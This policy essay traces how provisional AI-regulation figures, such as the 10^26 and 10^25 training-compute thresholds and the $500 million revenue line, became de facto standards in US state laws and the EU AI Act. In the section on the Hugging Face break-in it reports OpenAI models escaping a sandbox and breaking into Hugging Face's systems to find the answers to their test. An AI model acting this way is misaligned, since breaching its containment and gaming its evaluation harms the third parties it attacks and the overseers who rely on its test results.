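# How provisional numbers in AI risk frameworks become de facto standards

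## What a provisional number is and how to tell that it has become a standard

A provisional number is a figure that its authors offered as interim, illustrative or open to revision. Documents about the risks of artificial intelligence contain many such figures, because their writers often have to choose a number before anyone knows the right one. Examples include how large a model must be before its developer must publish a safety plan, and how long a company may go between tests. Some of these figures later reappear in laws, audits and contracts. A figure is a de facto standard if people treat it as binding, whether or not any rule requires them to follow it. Hardening is the process by which a provisional number becomes a de facto or legal standard.

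The $500 million revenue line is a recent case. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53, a bill on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), set the line for "large" developers at $100 million a year. Lawmakers raised it to $500 million "to address opposition concerns" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), and the governor signed the bill that September. New York's RAISE Act had measured developers by computing power and its cost. In 2026 New York replaced that test with the same $500 million revenue line as California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

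The $500 million threshold was a bargaining figure. Nobody had called it a guess, but anyone with enough votes could change it while the bill was a draft. An earlier version also let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, as the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in July. The amendments that raised the threshold removed that power and left only an annual report in which the state's technology department recommends changes to the legislature. LawAI, a legal research group, had warned that updating mechanisms would probably drop out of California's AI bills "without key champions".

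### Thresholds, tier boundaries and multipliers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds that value. In ordinary use, the word means the value at which a duty, test or classification starts to apply. SB 53, for example, classes a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Over time, the value may become too high or too low, or the quantity may stop tracking the risk, so Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the quantity as well as the value.

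A tier boundary is a threshold that separates two levels of a graded scheme, such as California's $500 million revenue threshold. A company that has trained a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and has certain duties to the state. If it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

A multiplier is a number that someone multiplies by another quantity to set a limit or a trigger. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act generally give a company a provider's duties if it modifies someone else's general-purpose model using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the trigger is 10^25, and if it took ten times as many, the trigger is 10^26. The trigger rises with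 the computing used for the original without anyone amending the rule, but the choice of one third can be as much of a guess as any fixed threshold.

### Training compute

Several of these figures count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish this total from a computer's speed, the number of operations it performs per second. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 would take about 10,000 such chips running at full speed for a year.

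Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, used a total for models and a speed of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, expands "FLOPs" as "floating-point operations per second," although the thresholds it is discussing are totals.

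For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate. The European Commission (2025) states it for large "dense" transformers, meaning models of the standard language-model design in which every parameter takes part in every step:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The six is a count of operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs

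6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just under 10^26. About 11 per cent more text would carry it over.

That gap is smaller than the uncertainty regulators tolerate. The Commission accepts any method whose result the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a reported 9 × 10^25 could mean a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. The Commission's alternative method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Its worked example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, or about 10^23 operations assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the total would be a fifth lower.

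People also disagree about what to count in the total. California's definition, in the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces, includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer discards, but excludes the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Two rules with the same numerical threshold may therefore cover different models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime attaches duties to inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions, although developers now get a good deal of capability that way.

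### What force a number has

The same figure can be a suggestion in one document and an order in another.

A company safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The company picks the numbers and can change them, but it has less freedom to do so once a statute refers to the framework. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of DLA Piper (2025). The committee's July analysis of the bill stressed that it set no particular standards for the framework's contents. The state can hold a company to the testing intervals and danger levels it publishes, even though the legislature chose none of them.

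A technical standard is a specification from a standards body, and adopting it is usually voluntary. It gains legal weight when a law refers to it. In the EU, a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators start by assuming it has obeyed the law. A code of practice carries less legal weight, but it is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance until such standards exist. Providers may stay outside the code, but the Commission then expects them to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and tells them they may face more requests for information. A provider can therefore depart from a figure in such a code, but doing so takes extra time and legal work.

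A statute binds everyone within its scope and is enforced with penalties. New York's amended act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Changing a number in a statute takes another vote, unless the legislature has given that power to an agency. An executive order can also bind companies, but a later president can revoke it with a signature.

An audit compares conduct with criteria that usually come from outside the audit, and a number in it separates a pass from a fail. The consequences of failing depend on who demanded the audit. California only asks developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, whereas Illinois requires third-party evaluation in its S.B. 315, as CSIS reports. An auditor who needs a pass mark and finds none in the law has to get one elsewhere, and a published figure is easier to defend than a new one.

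A contract binds only the parties who sign it, but they can write in any number, including one from a draft, a foreign statute or a consultant's guide, without approval from a legislature or standards body. For a small supplier with one large customer, a figure in their contract may matter more than any statute.

### Three tests of hardening

Legal force alone does not settle whether a number has hardened. A statute can contain a figure that no company comes near, and an industry can run on a figure from an appendix. Three tests help to tell:

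1. Repetition: do later documents repeat the number without the caveat or the reasoning that came with it?
2. Survival: does the number stay in use after its source has gone or its evidence has failed?
3. Conduct: do people arrange what they do around it?

Repetition is the easiest sign to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes its limit on training as one "we have suggested as a starting point". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates the limits in several treaty proposals and lists this one as 10^24, without that qualification. Tables have to be this brief, but someone who takes the figure from the table gets no hint that the limit was expected to change.

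A caveat can also be lost only in part. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offered "an early outline" of possible legislation, which proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model in its own AI research. Within days, Gould and Bostock (2026) modelled the lower end of the range in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They give the range in the text but only the 60-day figure in the title. One title is weak evidence that the number has become a standard. The test becomes more informative when lawmakers, auditors or buyers omit the caveat.

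Showing that a number has survived requires a dated event, such as a repeal, a retraction or a study that overturns the original estimate. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and its 10^26 line reappeared that autumn in SB 53, so the figure remained in use after its source was gone. It is harder to show that a figure has survived the failure of its evidence, since there may never have been agreed evidence for it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a research literature in which some defend compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk. Continued use of a figure during such a dispute does not show survival. The $500 million line has not yet been tested in this way, since both statutes are still in place.

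Developers' conduct is the most direct sign that a number has become a de facto standard, and the hardest to establish. The evidence would be behaviour that would make little sense without the number, such as a training run that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations when the budget allowed for more. But a run may stop there because the money ran out. Outsiders also depend on what developers choose to report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical means of checking the figures. A cluster of models just under a threshold could therefore mean that developers limited their training or that they under-reported it.

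### Copying and independent arrival

Two documents with the same number may have reached it separately, or one may have copied the other. If five groups work out the same limit independently, their agreement is some confirmation of it, but if four copied the fifth, there is still only one estimate.

Limits are likely to match by coincidence when people favour round numbers. Every limit on operations in the table in *How to Catch a GPU* is a power of ten. If four authors each chose at random from the six powers of ten from 10^22 to 10^27, the chance that at least two would agree is 72 per cent. Real authors should agree more often, because they all have the same few large models in view. Two of the proposals share both a ban above 10^27 operations and regulation above 10^25, but their limits on computing speed differ by a factor of ten, so the table alone cannot show whether either borrowed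 from the other.

Frameworks that share a figure may use it to measure different things. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes how Executive Order 14110 used 10^23 operations as a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Commission uses 10^23 to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It seems to have reached that figure independently, since it published its own calculations from eight existing models to support it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but counts only AI-related revenue and adds an alternative test of $1 billion in research spending. A conglomerate with large sales and a small AI business could therefore meet California's threshold but not Anthropic's.

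Good evidence of copying is a citation, identical wording, or a statement by someone who drafted the text. The executive order and SB 53 both contain the phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which two drafters are unlikely to have arrived at independently. There is more evidence for New York. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the framework requirements, including the defined term "catastrophic risk", "are copied from" California's act. Davis Polk reports that the governor had also made approval of the bill conditional on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. This evidence is enough to explain why both states' laws use the $500 million figure.

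The origin of the $100 million in the earlier drafts is less clear. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 operations whose training cost more than $100 million, according to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original act used the same two figures together, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so it probably borrowed them. In the draft of SB 53, though, $100 million was a revenue threshold. The same senator wrote both California bills, so the figure may have carried over through anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen influences their later numerical judgements. It may also have been chosen because it is a round number.

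Sometimes the origin of a standard number cannot be traced. The aim of holding global warming to 2°C, which governments wrote into the Paris Agreement in 2015, has a well-known early appearance in Nordhaus (1975), *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, a working paper whose cover states that such papers are "not intended for distribution outside of IIASA", the research institute that issued it. That early appearance does not establish the paper as the target's source, and IDDRI, a French policy institute that looked for the target's first appearance, concluded that it has "no clear origin".

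## The 10^26 training-compute line in United States law

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies building the most powerful AI models to report what they were training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what they found when they tested it for dangerous abilities. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the "technical conditions" that determined which models counted, and to update them regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

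The order was unusually plain about when its provisional number should end, but Commerce never reached that point. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept 10^26. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the stopgap remained the order's only general threshold for models.

### Where the figure came from

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, had taken about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The threshold therefore excluded existing models and would apply to the next generation or the one after. Outside commentators guessed at the time that this was the purpose, and some suspected that officials had settled the figure in private talks with the large developers. A threshold of 4 × 10^25 or 7 × 10^25 would also have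 excluded existing models, and the most likely reason for choosing 10^26 instead is that it is the next power of ten.

If the guesses are right, the figure reflected the size of models in October 2023, not the point at which a model becomes dangerous, which nobody had estimated.

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates the cost of reaching the threshold with Nvidia's H100, a newer chip than the A100. At 40 per cent of its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, one H100 performs 8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 34.7 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour costs about $69 million. A run of 10^25 would cost about $7 million. These sums leave out salaries, failed experiments and data, but they show that cost kept all but a few organisations from crossing the line in early 2024, and that more companies could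 be expected to afford it later.

### From the order into other laws

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature debated in 2024, was the first major bill to take up the figure. It repeated the order's wording, added the $100 million condition on training cost, and borrowed the order's figure for the speed of computing clusters. The drafters did not mean 10^26 to be permanent, and from 2027 a state agency was to set the compute figure by regulation. But in the bill's text, as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces it, the original definition stays operative until the agency adopts a new one. Biden's order had likewise kept its initial figure in force until officials replaced it.

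Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. That objection applies to any threshold based on model size. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations. He probably accepted it because it demands much less of developers than SB 1047 did.

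Between the veto and the signature, the figure appeared in a federal export rule. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, restricted exports of advanced chips and some trained models. It used 10^26 to identify the "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025. By that summer the order and the export rule were both gone, but lawmakers were still writing 10^26 into bills. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used it in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which had the same threshold.

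South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26, as one of several conditions for its safety duties. It is unclear whether Korean officials copied the figure or reached it on their own.

There is less doubt about the American states. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, extending the scheme to a third state. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, calls it the third element of "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set" with the California and New York laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) raises the possibility that such converging requirements amount to a "de facto" national standard without a federal one. That would be convenient for companies, which could follow one set of rules in all three states.

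Some people repeated the number carelessly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that members had that September, describes SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", when it is a total. It also lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models, though neither appears to meet SB 53's own definition. In a note published by Willison (2025) six months earlier, a writer reports that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". R1 is built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying those figures together and by six gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. When California wrote "frontier model" into law, people already used the phrase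 for models below the threshold.

### The figures that did change

Most of the other numbers in these bills moved, some of them several times.

| Text | Compute line | Money test | Harm that counts as catastrophic or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage |
| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
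| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 10^26 | Revenue over $100 million | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| SB 53 as signed (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |

The amendments that raised SB 53's revenue threshold also cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

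The lobbying may have left 10^26 alone partly because the revenue threshold was an easier target. A company knows its revenue and can see at once whether a threshold of $100 million or $500 million will cover it. Its future training runs are harder to predict, and in 2025 few companies expected to pass 10^26 soon. The legislature also found a way to address complaints about the compute threshold without changing it. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", which addressed any worry that 10^26 would come to cover small firms as computing got cheaper.

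Adding a second threshold can also change the effect of the first. SB 1047 applied only to models that passed both tests, so the stricter test decided which models it covered. On Clark's assumptions, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in early 2024, so the dollar test was already the stricter one. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, quotes a higher cost estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It puts a run of 10^26 operations at about $155 million in 2024, falling to $31 million by 2029. At the 2029 price, a developer would have to perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. The bill also raised the dollar figure each year with inflation, even though computing was getting cheaper. If Newsom had signed it, the effective threshold would have risen roughly threefold in five years while the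 statute's compute figure stayed at 10^26.

SB 53 does not have this fault, because a developer's revenue determines how many duties it has, not whether its model is covered. The compute line stays at 10^26 in practice as well as on paper. More models cross it as computing gets cheaper, though more efficient training also lets more capable models stay under it. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 legal overview of such thresholds, predicts that these efficiency gains will make them less useful, and cites laboratories that have already trained sophisticated models with less computing than their predecessors took.

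### California's annual review

Supporters of SB 53 in 2025 regarded the 10^26 threshold as open to revision. Anthropic, the first big developer to endorse the bill, called the figure "an acceptable starting point" and listed the way the bill selects models among the things to improve. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

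The act also requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the committee's September analysis, the department may propose criteria based on what a model can do, not only new threshold values.

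The act also tells the department what to weigh. It must look at the standards and guidance of other jurisdictions, including federal and international ones, and consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. Three more factors, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out, concern how a definition works in practice:

- whether a developer can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that the definition will cover it;
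- how complex it is to work out who is covered;
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

There are two reasons to keep a compute threshold: it is simple, and developers can tell before training whether a model will cross it, because they have to budget their computing in advance. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't be run until the model exists. LawAI had made much the same case in its advice to California, arguing that any threshold will become obsolete but that compute, preferably combined with other measures, was for the time being the clearest and most measurable choice. Compute is harder for outsiders to verify, because they mostly have to rely on the developer's own figure for the total.

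An official who follows the instruction to consider other jurisdictions when reviewing the threshold will find 10^26 in New York and South Korea and in the text of a revoked executive order. New York aligned its law with California's, and California took its wording from the order, so the apparent agreement would largely be the result of copying.

The department can only recommend changes, whereas the Attorney General could have changed the definition of a covered developer by regulation under the power that lawmakers deleted. Part of the difference is speed. If the department recommends a new figure on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes it that year, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, more than four years after Biden's stopgap. An Attorney General with rulemaking power would not have needed to wait for a vote, although companies could have challenged the regulation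 in court. As of early December 2026, the first report is not yet due and the clause has had no effect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, and at first sight it looks like a failure of the compute line. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no access to the open internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its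 models were responsible.

OpenAI came forward by choice. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the event not to have met SB 53's "reporting threshold". A reader who knows the act mainly for its 10^26 training-compute line could easily take that to mean the models were too small.

The text of the act points elsewhere. A developer must report an event if two conditions hold: the model involved is a frontier model, which is where 10^26 comes in, and the event is a "critical safety incident". The act recognises four kinds of incident:

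- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which brings in the figures of 50 people and $1 billion;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

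*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at LawAI, checks the break-in against this list and finds the same definition in the New York and Illinois laws. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out every category except deception. Whether the models' conduct counts as deception is debatable. They bypassed restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task, without hiding anything. Arnold and Llerena think the last element, a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. They conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report.

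KQED gives the further reason that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the deception category and only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena consider this element of the deception category arguably met.

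Arnold and Llerena treat the models as frontier models and attribute the difficulty entirely to the definition of an incident. Neither they nor KQED name 10^26 as the obstacle. If that definition excludes the event, the amount of training compute makes no difference, because a model trained with 10^28 operations could have done the same thing and its developer would have had the same argument for not reporting it. The incident is therefore poor evidence against the compute line and no evidence for it.

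It does bear on the harm requirements. In September 2025, lawmakers narrowed certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", again as a concession to opponents' concerns. Ten months later, that change excluded the kind of warning the act was meant to produce.

The reform proposals that followed addressed the same issue. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend it to serious incidents involving models still in training or evaluation. On 18 September Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which ordered state agencies to advise him on changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control and covers the recent cases. He also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models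 and independent auditors stationed inside the laboratories, but the order does not mention training compute.

The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mainly proposes baseline state standards, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting, emergency powers to shut down a model, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The summary refers to standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would make 10^26 irrelevant to the baseline duties. A legislature would still have to define an AI company, and would probably choose a threshold again to do so. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, appeared eight days earlier and lists which companies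 the policies should cover among the design choices California still has to make.

### Models below the line, and the proposal of 10^25

Better evidence about the compute line came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who stated that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations. Claude models were among the most capable in the world that year.

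Under SB 53, a single model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but its duties mostly concern its frontier models. It must publish a safety framework for those models, issue a transparency report when it deploys one, and report critical safety incidents involving one. For its other models, the act only encourages it to report incidents. On McCandlish's account, these main requirements do not apply to most of the models that a leading developer released in the first year the law was in force. If one of those models had broken into Hugging Face, its developer would not have had to report the break-in, even under a better definition of an incident, because the model was below the compute line.

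McCandlish's statement comes from the company, and outsiders cannot check it. The counting method also matters, because a model could be under the line before fine-tuning but over it once fine-tuning is included, as California requires. Still, Anthropic had little reason to understate the figures to escape the law, since it was asking for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. The earlier note about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic said had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, also supports the statement.

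The disclosure also does not suggest that Anthropic kept its training runs under 10^26 to avoid regulation. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish safety policies and test results, and Anthropic was already publishing both. Few companies would give up useful computing to avoid such light duties. More efficient training explains the same facts without that motive.

As a remedy, Anthropic proposed lowering the line for frontier models to 10^25, the figure the EU already uses for its strictest tier. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, attacked the idea on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with the leading models, so rules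 written for the most advanced systems would also apply to smaller companies. On this argument, established laboratories would gain an advantage because smaller companies are less able to absorb the cost.

The two figures, 10^27 for leading models and less than 10^26 for most of Anthropic's, can both be right. The largest models may take 10^27 operations to train while capable models just behind them take less than 10^26. If so, the gap in compute between a 10^25 model and the largest one is a poor measure of how harmless the smaller model would be. Sacks's comparison assumes that compute tracks capability closely, which McCandlish's disclosure gives reason to doubt.

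Sacks has a stronger case about the number of developers affected. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. On those figures, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models covered. The additional models would come disproportionately from smaller developers.

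How much this burdens the companies Sacks has in mind depends on what the law requires. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to report critical incidents and publish a short report that includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Those duties are unlikely to decide which companies survive. Compulsory outside testing would be a heavier burden. A 10^25 line combined with the revenue and research-spending criteria in Anthropic's policy proposal would exempt most of these companies, but without such criteria Sacks's objection is serious.

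Neither side has offered a reason why risk should begin at 10^25 or 10^26. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would not need revising as runs grow, and their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, a far steadier number than a fixed threshold gives. But it would not have helped with the models McCandlish described, because with the largest runs near 10^27, the threshold would again be about 10^26.

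## The EU's 10^25, 10^23 and one-third figures

The 10^25 threshold that Anthropic proposed for American law has been part of EU law since the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Unlike with California's 10^26 threshold, a company can argue that the EU threshold should not apply to its model, and officials can change the number without a new vote on the Act. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have changed it.

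### How Article 51 works

The Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of those "with systemic risk", who must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Another article of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do.

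Nobody can test a model against that definition before the model exists, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the affected party disproves it.

Under the third paragraph, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law under a power the legislature has given it. Either the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block one, but neither has to pass it. The Commission judges when a change is necessary, even though "shall" sounds like a duty, and the article sets no date for a review.

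Lawmakers expected the figure to change. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, describes it as "an initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time", in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), similarly says that the Act "initially lays down" the 10^25 figure.

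The most advanced models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023, so the level of capability that meets the definition has risen. The European Commission writes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it does not take the term to mean a fixed level of capability. Because the 10^25 threshold stays the same while training runs grow, more models pass it without being among the most advanced. The presumption is therefore wrong more often, and each provider has to prove the error for its own model.

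### Contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the 10^25 threshold. The notice can be due before training starts, because companies plan their computing in advance. The provider reports its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, but the second figure adds little precision because the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent.

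When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is an exception. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding details of the model's design, size and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a capable model with good safeguards still poses a systemic risk that someone has to manage. The provider's duties apply while the Commission considers the case. A provider whose arguments succeed must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still return the model to the systemic-risk class by a separate decision.

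The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. A provider whose model is at 1.1 × 10^25 should therefore have an easier case than one whose model is at 8 × 10^25, which gives providers just above the threshold some relief without an amendment.

It is unclear how many providers have contested the presumption. The guidelines do not commit the Commission to publishing the requests or their outcomes, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets. Until those figures are available, it is hard to say that the right to object keeps the number flexible in practice.

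### The choice of 10^25 in 2023

CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, writes that the Act originally dealt with AI systems and the contexts in which people use them. When ChatGPT and other large general-purpose models appeared during the legislative process, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules that relied on training compute. Parliament and Council reached a final agreement in December 2023. Algolia's *Article 52a* preserves an earlier version of the rule under its old number, and that version already contains the 10^25 figure.

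The reasons for that value are less well documented. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, write that it was "likely established" to capture models as capable as the most advanced of the time. They are outside experts who wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, so their "likely" suggests that no clear explanation was available to them.

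The figures fit their guess. In the Epoch AI data that Kumar and Manning use, no model had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2022, and four had by the end of 2023. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25. The EU chose the power of ten just below the leading models. About six weeks earlier, the White House had chosen the one just above, 10^26. The EU seems to have wanted to regulate the models already on sale.

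Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates that a training run of 10^25 operations costs $10.4 million and one of 10^26 costs $104 million, after adding 50% to the basic estimates for bugs and failed runs. On older A100 chips, 10^26 operations would cost $119 million before that allowance. In early 2024, very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had anticipated.

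### How the Commission arrived at 10^23

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but offers no test for either. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines with an "indicative criterion", under which a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

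The 10^23 figure, unlike 10^25, has a published derivation. A recital of the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission converted this parameter count into training operations by looking at eight small commercial-scale models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations, with a median of about 1.6 × 10^23, to which the nearest power of ten is 10^23. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model with exactly a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations.

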